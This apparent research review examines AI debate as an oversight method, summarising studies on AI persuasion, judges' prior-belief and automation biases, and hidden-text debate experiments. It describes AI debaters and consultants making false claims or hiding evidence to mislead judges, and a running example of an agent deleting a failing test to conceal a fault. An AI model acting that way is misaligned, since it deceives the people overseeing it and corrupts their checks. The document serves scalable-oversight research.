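One version of GPT-4o was more persuasive but less accurate when told to use information. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That is roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones, up from at most 8 true and 2 false.

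The false claims were probably a by-product of saying more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. So false claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones. That is still a problem for debate, because a debater who may invent claims can always produce more.

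In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters, but it also wrote an average of 294 words per message, while they wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached on their earlier performance.

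The limit also changed the pace of the conversation, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners could barely tell when persuaders were misleading them. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

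These listeners may have counted claims, as the students counted weak arguments, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that more claims also give each listener a better chance of hearing the one that matters to them. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed without much thought fade sooner. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, 14% of AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders', so the opinions that AI had changed didn't fade faster. People may have thought about the claims quite carefully but had no way to tell which were true.

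Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report more favourable results. AI models tried to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories, and belief fell by an average of 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Neither halving the AI's word count nor presenting the exchange as a debate made a detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. In a second experiment, one message written for the individual had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

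This suggests that people respond to content rather than the number of words. The shorter conversations still contained about 18 factual claims, down from 26, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' limit removed about two thirds of the claims. A debater limited only in word count might therefore remain nearly as persuasive if it fits more claims into each sentence.

But the AI was arguing against theories that are mostly false, so participants would have changed their minds in the same direction whether they were moved by good evidence or by anything that looked like evidence. A judge needs to distinguish good evidence from what only looks like evidence. To test whether people can, researchers would also need to have AI make the best case it can for the false side.

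### When someone can answer back

Apart from the conflicting witnesses and the paired explanations, people in these experiments heard only one side. The political experiments measured how far opinions moved on questions with no agreed answer, so they can't show how often a judge would pick the right side of a debate. An opponent could make just as many claims, which would remove the advantage of quantity. The opponent could also tell the judge which of the other side's claims are false, which nobody did for the listeners who failed to notice false claims.

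Answering a claim usually takes more words than making one. Suppose each debater has 200 words per turn, a claim takes 20 words and a convincing refutation takes 50. Alice makes ten claims, and three are false. That is about the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions. Bob can refute all three and have 50 words left for his own case. If six are false, he can refute only four and has no room for his own case.

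A judge who follows the rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate would side with Bob either way, but one who counts surviving claims would find at least six for Alice and at most two for Bob. Since the one-flaw rule works poorly for many informal arguments, the judge can't simply ignore the count. Limiting how many claims each side may make would reduce the problem, but it would put an honest debater at some disadvantage if their case depends on many small facts.

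## How much do prior beliefs decide the verdict?

A judge who can't tell which of Alice's claims are false may rely on what they believed before the debate. A judge who thinks AI agents often cut corners, for example, will readily accept that this one deleted a failing test to hide a fault. This prior belief may be well founded, and ignoring it would waste information. But if it also affects how strong each argument seems, the debate may fail to correct it when it is wrong.

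### Belief against argument quality

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, compared the influence of prior beliefs and argument quality in three experiments published in the journal *Cognition*. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes their method. The psychologists wrote good and bad arguments about ten political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US. The good arguments gave statistics or explained a cause, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants said how true they thought eight of the claims were and then rated one argument about each.

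Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but the gap between arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was about three times as large. Asking for people's beliefs first might have suggested that those beliefs were relevant, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first. The results were the same.

The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used almost the same sentences in a different order but had opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning.

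*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of how large these effects are. In this closely related experiment, 152 Americans rated their belief in each claim on a seven-point scale and the quality of a 75-word argument on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than self-contradictory ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed the quality rating by 1.95 points.

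That comparison sets the largest possible difference in belief against a fixed difference in quality, and most judges won't have extreme beliefs. If we number the belief scale from −3 to 3, each step towards a claim raised the rating of an argument for it by 0.30 and lowered the rating of an argument against it by 0.35. We can use this to estimate what would happen if one debater made a good argument and the other made a bad one for the side the judge already favoured:

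| Judge's belief in the side with the bad argument | Good argument against a self-contradictory one | Good argument against an appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|
| Slight (1) | Good one ahead by 0.14 | Good one ahead by 0.80 |
| Moderate (2) | Bad one ahead by 0.51 | Good one ahead by 0.15 |
| Extreme (3) | Bad one ahead by 1.16 | Bad one ahead by 0.50 |

On these figures, a good argument usually outweighs a mild prior but not a strong one, and a moderate prior outweighs a good argument if the bad argument's flaw is hard to see. This is only a rough guide, because participants rated one argument per topic and never saw the two sides answer each other.

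Belief raised or lowered the ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts, so people with strong beliefs could still tell good arguments from bad. In a different analysis of such ratings, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling them apart. Belief therefore seems to favor one side without making the judge worse at spotting fallacies.

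The reason belief has this effect is less clear. One idea is that an argument we agree with reminds us of other reasons for the same conclusion, which we then credit to the argument. If so, people should falsely "remember" reading supporting statements that weren't there. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, gave 112 participants a surprise memory test and found no consistent pattern of such false memories. Belief again had a larger effect than quality (1.2 points versus 0.68).

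### Rating evidence and changing one's mind

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the classic experiment on how people treat unwelcome evidence, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They chose 48 Stanford students, half strong supporters of the death penalty and half strong opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, with criticisms of both. The students tended to accept the study that supported their view and find fault with the other, which the researchers called biased assimilation.

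Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated this part of the experiment with 118 people online and found the same bias. Participants in both experiments rated how convincing each study was, from −8 to 8:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
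| Study finding that it doesn't | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. This second finding has held up less well. Lord and colleagues had asked people how much their attitudes had changed, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization on the death penalty when they asked the same way. But no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after reading has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that people with moderate views sometimes become more extreme, but not often.

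The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence participants saw for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both shifted their views toward the evidence they received.

People can thus call a study unconvincing and still shift their beliefs toward its conclusion. This is encouraging for debate, because a sound argument can weaken a judge's wrong prior even when the judge gives the argument a low rating. But it may not weaken the prior enough to change the verdict. A judge who goes from 90% to 60% sure of the wrong answer still rewards the wrong debater.

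Part of the bias seems to come from where people look for mistakes. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and so judge them weaker. A judge working alone may never find the flaw in an argument they like. In debate, the opponent looks for the flaw, and the judge only has to recognize it once the opponent points it out, which is easier than finding it.

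### Why discounting can be rational

It can be reasonable to trust a source less because it has said something improbable. Suppose a source is equally likely to be reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it picks one of two answers at random. If *p* is the probability the judge gives to a claim before the source asserts it, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

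0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.25).

Even an unbiased judge whose trust in a source starts at 0.5 raises it to 0.64 after hearing a claim the judge thought 90% likely, and lowers it to 0.17 after hearing one the judge thought 10% likely. This is because unreliable sources are more likely than reliable ones to say false things, and an improbable claim is probably false.

Even so, the judge should raise the probability they give the improbable claim from 10% to 25%. Guess and Coppock similarly found that people can rate unwelcome evidence as poor and still shift their beliefs in its direction.

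Benoît and Dubra (2016) go further in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, arguing that even polarization is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias. This could happen if people disagree about what the evidence means. Imagine a log showing that the agent read the duplicate test before deleting the failing one. A suspicious judge finds the log incriminating because she thinks agents with something to hide prepare an excuse first. A trusting judge thinks agents with something to hide act in haste, so he takes the same log as a sign of innocence. Both become more confident without making a mistake in reasoning, though at least one must be wrong about how agents behave.

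### Telling bias from sound use of a prior

Bayes' rule can be written as

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The prior belongs in the first term. A judge makes a mistake by also shrinking the likelihood ratio just because the conclusion is unwelcome, since this counts the prior twice.

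For example, suppose a judge favours Alice by 4 to 1, and Bob then produces evidence that is 6 times as likely if he is right. The odds should become 6 to 4 for Bob, a 60% probability that he is right, so he should win. If the judge treats the evidence as only twice as likely because it favours Bob, the odds become 4 to 2 for Alice, and she wins.

A low rating for an unwelcome argument doesn't prove that a reader is counting their prior beliefs twice. If the argument depends on facts the reader can't check, an improbable conclusion is a reason to doubt those facts. Such doubts can't explain the results of Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment, because the left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stated nearly the same facts. But a reader who cares more about bodily autonomy than about the other considerations in an argument might reasonably think that, taken together, they support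 legal abortion. Questions of value are a poor test for bias, because how well the conclusion follows depends partly on the reader's values.

Bias is easier to find on questions with known answers. Researchers can ask judges for their prior and for how likely the evidence would be if each side were right, then compare their final belief with the one Bayes' rule gives, as Harris and colleagues did with arguments about Hitler. Researchers can also check how confidence changes over many questions. When an answer is wrong, a good reasoner who looks for evidence should on average become less confident in it. Their confidence may rise on some questions because they find nothing, but it should fall much further on those where they find the mistake.

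### Trusting a machine's answer

Knowing that an answer came from an AI system also gives the judge a prior. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found this tendency to be stronger when people have a lot to think about. They also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found that when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

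In an influential experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge, participants had sent more messages when they got the answer wrong (5.6 on average) than when they got it right (4.5). In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. According to the published version of *Confirmation bias*, participants did best when they sent no messages at all.

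Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and, without the model, would guess among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. If the model is right 95% of the time, they score 97%, only two points more than the model alone.

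The link between more messages and wrong answers isn't conclusive, since people probably ask more about harder questions. The link also didn't appear on the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to finish reading. They rarely knew anything about those stories beforehand, so relying on prior knowledge would not have helped them much.

To rule the strategy out, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each with the help of GPT-3.5. The model's own answer was right for three of the four, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer:

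| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before using the model | 55% |
| Participants who only talked to the model | 69% |
| Participants who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Participants would have done better on average by always accepting the model's answer. Reading the arguments made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, but participants who read them moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when it was wrong. This second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons. Participants who read both arguments were also less well calibrated, probably because the others put more confidence in a model that was usually right.

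Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, or about 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions won't work as well on a model that is consistently wrong or trying to deceive.

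### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

These participants couldn't look anything up and spent about seven minutes on each question. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The participants gave their own probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then gave their probability twice more, before and after the research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also saw a list of things to check, written by GPT-4.

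Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, both below GPT-4's 75%. More worryingly, the research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This still happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. In the published version, one person who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote that "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" had turned up. This is an argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how likely the person was to find a mistake if there was one. Suppose someone starts out 75% confident that the AI is right, would find evidence of a mistake 20% of the time when it is wrong, and would never find any when it is right. Finding nothing should raise their confidence only to 79%. Over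 many wrong answers, their average confidence should fall from 75% to 63%, because they would discover the mistake in a fifth of those answers and their confidence would drop to zero.

The freelancers' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they failed the test for sound use of a prior. This may not have been entirely their fault. Models learn mostly from the kind of text people find online, so the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones on which the easiest material to find is misleading. Experts also thought that only 39% of the suggestions on the list of things to check would help a non-expert find the right answer.

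Ten other people answered the same questions by researching online, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others got only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but seeing the same AI answer may have led the others to make the same mistakes instead of different ones.

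Both studies used a baseline in which an AI argues for the answer it favours. This is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy, because the AI can be right far more than half the time and a judge can do well just by believing it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten this baseline with a leading model as the adviser. But neither study was a real debate. In the first, the arguments for the two answers didn't respond to each other, and in the second, nobody argued against GPT-4.

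### What priors do to a debate

We can use the earlier model of a judge choosing between a sound argument and a fallacious one to see how much a prior helps or hurts. With no prior, the judge is right 77% of the time. If a prior worth one standard deviation favours the right side, accuracy rises to 92%, and if it favours the wrong side, accuracy falls to 51%. The prior improves average accuracy only if it favours the right side on more than about 62% of questions. If it does so on 75% of questions, the judge's average accuracy is 82%.

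A judge can therefore gain from having priors and still be a poor judge of the questions that matter most. Developers want debate for cases where people's first impression is wrong, but in this example the judge does no better than a coin toss in those cases, even after the debate. If most judges share the prior, their errors are also systematic, and debaters trained on their verdicts would learn to argue for the popular answer. Experiments that select judges by their existing beliefs can test how much a live opponent reduces this problem.

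If the judge knows which answer the AI favours, the debate can become almost irrelevant. If the AI has been right on 95% of similar questions, the odds in its favour are 19 to 1, and a rational judge should overrule it only on evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Informal arguments are rarely that strong, so the judge will nearly always side with the AI, be right about 95% of the time, and tell the developer almost nothing new.

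Hiding the AI's answer from the judge would make the verdict more informative. Suppose a judge who doesn't know the AI's answer is right 77% of the time, and the judge's mistakes are independent of the AI's. If this judge decides against the AI's answer, the developer can combine the verdict with the AI's record and lower the probability that the answer is right from 95% to about 85%. That drop is too small to overturn the answer, but it may justify a closer look.

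Hiding the answer from the judge doesn't work when the judge can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a powerful model is being truthful when it claims to share its developers' goals. The judge knows what the model's answer would be, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things. Its record on law or medicine is weak evidence about its goals, since a model with different goals could answer those questions just as well.

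## How accurate are judges when debaters can quote evidence?

Researchers can keep a judge's prior beliefs out of a debate by asking about something the judge has never heard of. In the hidden-text design, two debaters read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. The judge knows less than the debaters, as someone supervising a very capable AI system would, but the researchers still know which answer is right.

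Four studies with human judges developed this design between 2022 and 2024. Their questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based mostly on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and the judge chose between two answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. Current work builds on these studies. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same test and design with AI judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues gave 369 people debates about detective stories they hadn't read. They found that devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Carro and colleagues used obscure scientific topics instead of a hidden text.

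### A brief look at the story

In the earliest of the four studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues let judges search the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. The judges were 194 online workers who had passed a reading test. The researchers also hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for a right or wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting snippets from the text. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

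Snippets quoted from the story made judges more accurate, but adding arguments to them did not help further. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled most hurried readers and that careful readers found the most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and snippets, and 71.7% with the story, snippets and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the snippets had been more accurate, while reading the arguments made no difference. Nearly a quarter had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

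These arguments included no rebuttals, so Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need them. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). One of its questions asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The honest writer quotes the ship's remarks about its masters and points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest writer replies that the masters are probably bounty hunters, since they want their captives undamaged. Each side also attacks the other's argument.

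This time the judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. They could also decline to answer, and in later rounds the researchers gave them a stronger financial reason to do so when unsure:

| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
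| Snippets (stronger reason to abstain) | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Snippets, arguments and rebuttals (stronger reason to abstain) | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to judges' accuracy. Bad writing probably wasn't the cause, because Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average. At least 85% of the rebuttals clearly addressed their intended argument.

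### Human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story at all. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, including 12 students from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotes. The platform highlighted these quotes, so the judge knew they matched the story word for word. Judges could take as long as they liked to read the arguments, question the debaters after each round, and decide when to end the debate. In 91% of debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so the design mostly kept them from favoring an answer at the start.

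The comparison was consultancy, in which the lone expert had twice as much space per turn. Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. These are the judges' accuracies, with the number of sessions in brackets:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

The ten-point advantage with human experts is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers also introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, by which time some participants had changed. When they allowed for differences between judges, the result was still barely significant. With GPT-4, they found no difference, but they could easily have missed an advantage of ten points.

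Judges did well in consultancies with GPT-4 partly because it was bad at lying. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, because they could reject that answer once they caught a clumsy lie. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, because its honest but unimpressive arguments left them in doubt.

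Accuracy also hides how costly the judges' mistakes were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. Being 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.15 before the deduction for length, and being 90% sure of the wrong one scores −3.32. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three conditions were between −1.16 and −1.24. Those judges would have scored better by saying 50% and not hearing the experts at all. The deduction for length explains only part of this. Judges who were right at least 74% of the time still lost most of what they gained by being too confident when they were wrong.

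Human debates were also shorter than human consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. By the end of a debate, the judge had seen about 3.5% of the story, so judges weren't succeeding by piecing together most of the text.

### Better AI debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found a clear benefit from debates between AI models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that couldn't see the story chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, or 300 for a consultant. The researchers kept 21 of 30 paid judges, based on their agreement with the others and the quality of their explanations. These judges never saw the stories and gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks, without learning whether they were right.

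Judges were right 88% of the time in debates, 78% in consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The 60% figure comes from a separate experiment on 24 other questions, so debate's 28-point gain over no help is less certain than its 10-point gain over consultancy. That 10-point gain is better supported than the one Michael and colleagues found. In seven earlier rounds of testing, with different questions and varying instructions, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy every time the researchers compared them. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

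In half of the arrangements, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round, but this made no difference to accuracy in debates. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The result also differs from that of Irving and Askell's informal trial, in which they let the judge ask questions after a misunderstanding had decided the previous debate. Perhaps questions help mostly when the judge has misunderstood something, which is less likely when the debate is about a short question on a story. Questions may also help less when the debaters are bad at answering them, although Khan and colleagues attributed only 5% of wrong verdicts in debates to an unanswered question.

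However, consultancy is an easier baseline to beat than an AI that argues for the answer it favours. An AI judge that could read the stories was right 92.5% of the time on questions of this kind, so a person who accepted an honest answer from such a model would do slightly better than the 88% that people achieved by judging debates. Developers would use debate because they may not know whether a model is honest, but these experiments didn't test whether debate improves on the answer a model would give if nobody told it which side to take.

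### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped their judges but not Parrish and colleagues' judges. In Michael and colleagues' study, the debaters always had to expect another reply, the judges could ask questions, and the judges couldn't look at the story.

Judges' questions are an unlikely explanation, since they did not improve accuracy in the larger study. The evidence on further replies is mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, and Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. But the judges in both studies were AI models. People may benefit more from replies, and some of the human judges in the 2023 study reached the wrong answer because they stopped after one round.

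Access to the story probably matters more. People who can search a story for 90 seconds already get about two thirds of the questions right, so a debate has less room to improve their accuracy. Judges with access also have to divide their time between the story and the arguments, while judges who can't see the story rely entirely on the arguments.

The studies also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues compared snippets and arguments with snippets alone, which measured what the arguments added. The later studies compared debate with consultancy, or with no help, which measured the effect of arguments and quotes together. None of them gave human judges both sides' quotes without the arguments while hiding the story. The arguments may therefore add little when the story is hidden too, and debate may work mainly because each side has a reason to produce the quotes the other would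 leave out.

The amount of quoted text can't explain why judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Human consultants gave the judge more new quoted text per round than two human debaters did together (402 characters against 362), and their judges still did worse. The opponent in a debate adds a different selection of quotes, whereas a dishonest consultant can quote accurately at length and still avoid the passage that gives the answer away.

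It is harder to explain why GPT-4 debates beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' study but not in the 2023 study. The GPT-4 debaters of 2023 quoted only 127 new characters per round, and 35% of their quoted text was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to bring new quotes each time, to criticize the opponent in the second round and to defend themselves in the third. Choosing the best of 16 versions can't be the whole explanation, because debate also beat consultancy in their first trial, which used the same GPT-4 model as the 2023 study and no such selection. Better instructions probably explain some of the difference, and chance may explain some too, since the 2023 study had so few GPT-4 sessions.

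### Where judges went wrong

Both research teams read the debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what had gone wrong. A single verdict could have several causes. These are some of the most common, as a share of wrong verdicts:

| Cause | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues |
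|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Honest side used the evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked an argument or evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| Judge trusted a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |

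The human percentages are rough because they come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, but the two studies agree on the main causes of error. In consultancy, a dishonest expert hides the decisive passage, and the judge can't tell whether the expert is hiding something or there is nothing to find. In debate, the honest debater can usually quote the decisive passage but doesn't always do so. In the study with AI debaters, this was mostly because honest debaters chose weak quotes or repeated old ones.

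Across all sessions, including those judged correctly, hidden evidence contributed to a mistake in about 14% of human consultancies and 16% of AI ones. An honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to a mistake in about 7% of human debates and 8% of AI ones.

Michael and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign, because more capable debaters should find the right passage more often, while more capable consultants should be better at hiding it. If honest debaters had never wasted evidence, accuracy could have risen to at most 91% in their debates and 96% in the later ones. But dishonest debaters would improve too. The researchers read only the debates that judges got wrong, so they can't tell how often a judge was right because the dishonest debater missed a better trick. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and note that identifying such a trick requires inventing it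 and guessing whether the judge would have fallen for it.

In a third of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped either after one round or just after changing sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round when a judge stops at either point would prevent some mistakes with little extra effort.

### Quotes the judge can trust

In the hidden-text design, a verified quote is the only thing the judge can be sure of. Khan and colleagues told debaters to mark every quotation. A program then checked whether each one matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge saw matching quotes in green and the rest in yellow, and was told to trust only the green ones. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

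The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with arguments only, with quotes only, and with both. Accuracy was highest with quotes only and lowest with arguments only, because the dishonest side could lie more easily without quotes. This fits the finding that snippets helped people and arguments didn't. But the judge in this test was GPT-4-Turbo, so nobody knows how much accuracy human judges would lose without quotes. AI judges also needed careful instructions to take verification into account. With the original instructions, relabelling one side's genuine quotes as unverified barely changed the AI judge's accuracy.

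The program checks only that the quoted words appear in the story. It doesn't check whether a character was lying or joking, or whether the next sentence retracts the quoted statement. An opponent can quote that next sentence, which is why verification works better in a debate than in a consultancy.

Quotes also can't show that something is missing from the story. When the honest writer says the story about the alien ship never mentions bounty hunters, the judge can't confirm it and has to rely on the opponent's failure to quote a mention, which is another argument from ignorance. Other answers are hard to support because the story only implies them. In the study with AI debaters, 26% of wrong verdicts in debates involved a right answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotes.

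Khan and colleagues caution that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who has never seen the real story couldn't tell it was invented. The researchers expect debates in other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also note that a more capable model may know things it can't cite a source for.

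In the dispute over the deleted test, software could confirm that a line Bob quotes is in the agent's log, and Alice could quote the lines around it. These quotes would settle why the agent deleted the test only if the log contains a reason and the judge believes that reason.

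## How accurate are judges when they cannot check the claims?

If the judge can't open the agent's log and no software confirms the quotes, Alice and Bob can each describe the log however they like. If all they offer is contradictory assertions, a careful judge should stay at 50%. The judge can do better only if they have relevant knowledge or one side argues better than the other. The few experiments that put people in this position found smaller gains than the experiments with verified quotes.

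### Controversial claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines don't work. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim in the set was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones.

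Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite answers or one GPT-4o consultant arguing for a randomly assigned answer. They could ask questions in both formats, and they answered again at the end.

The AI advisers could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, with reliable sources for the true side and misinformation for the false side. Judges saw the citations but could not access the sources. Highlighted passages were not guaranteed to appear in the source, unlike the green quotes in Khan and colleagues' study. GPT-4o had also expanded the search results to give the advisers more to cite.

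In 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 consultancy sessions, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultant's effect depended on whether it was right and whether the judge already agreed with it. These are the shares of judges who ended with the right answer:

| | Judge started right | Judge started wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
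| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Wrong consultants therefore persuaded about half of the judges who initially disagreed with them to abandon the right answer. Judges agreed with the consultant in 50% of sessions at the start and 73% at the end. They were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong.

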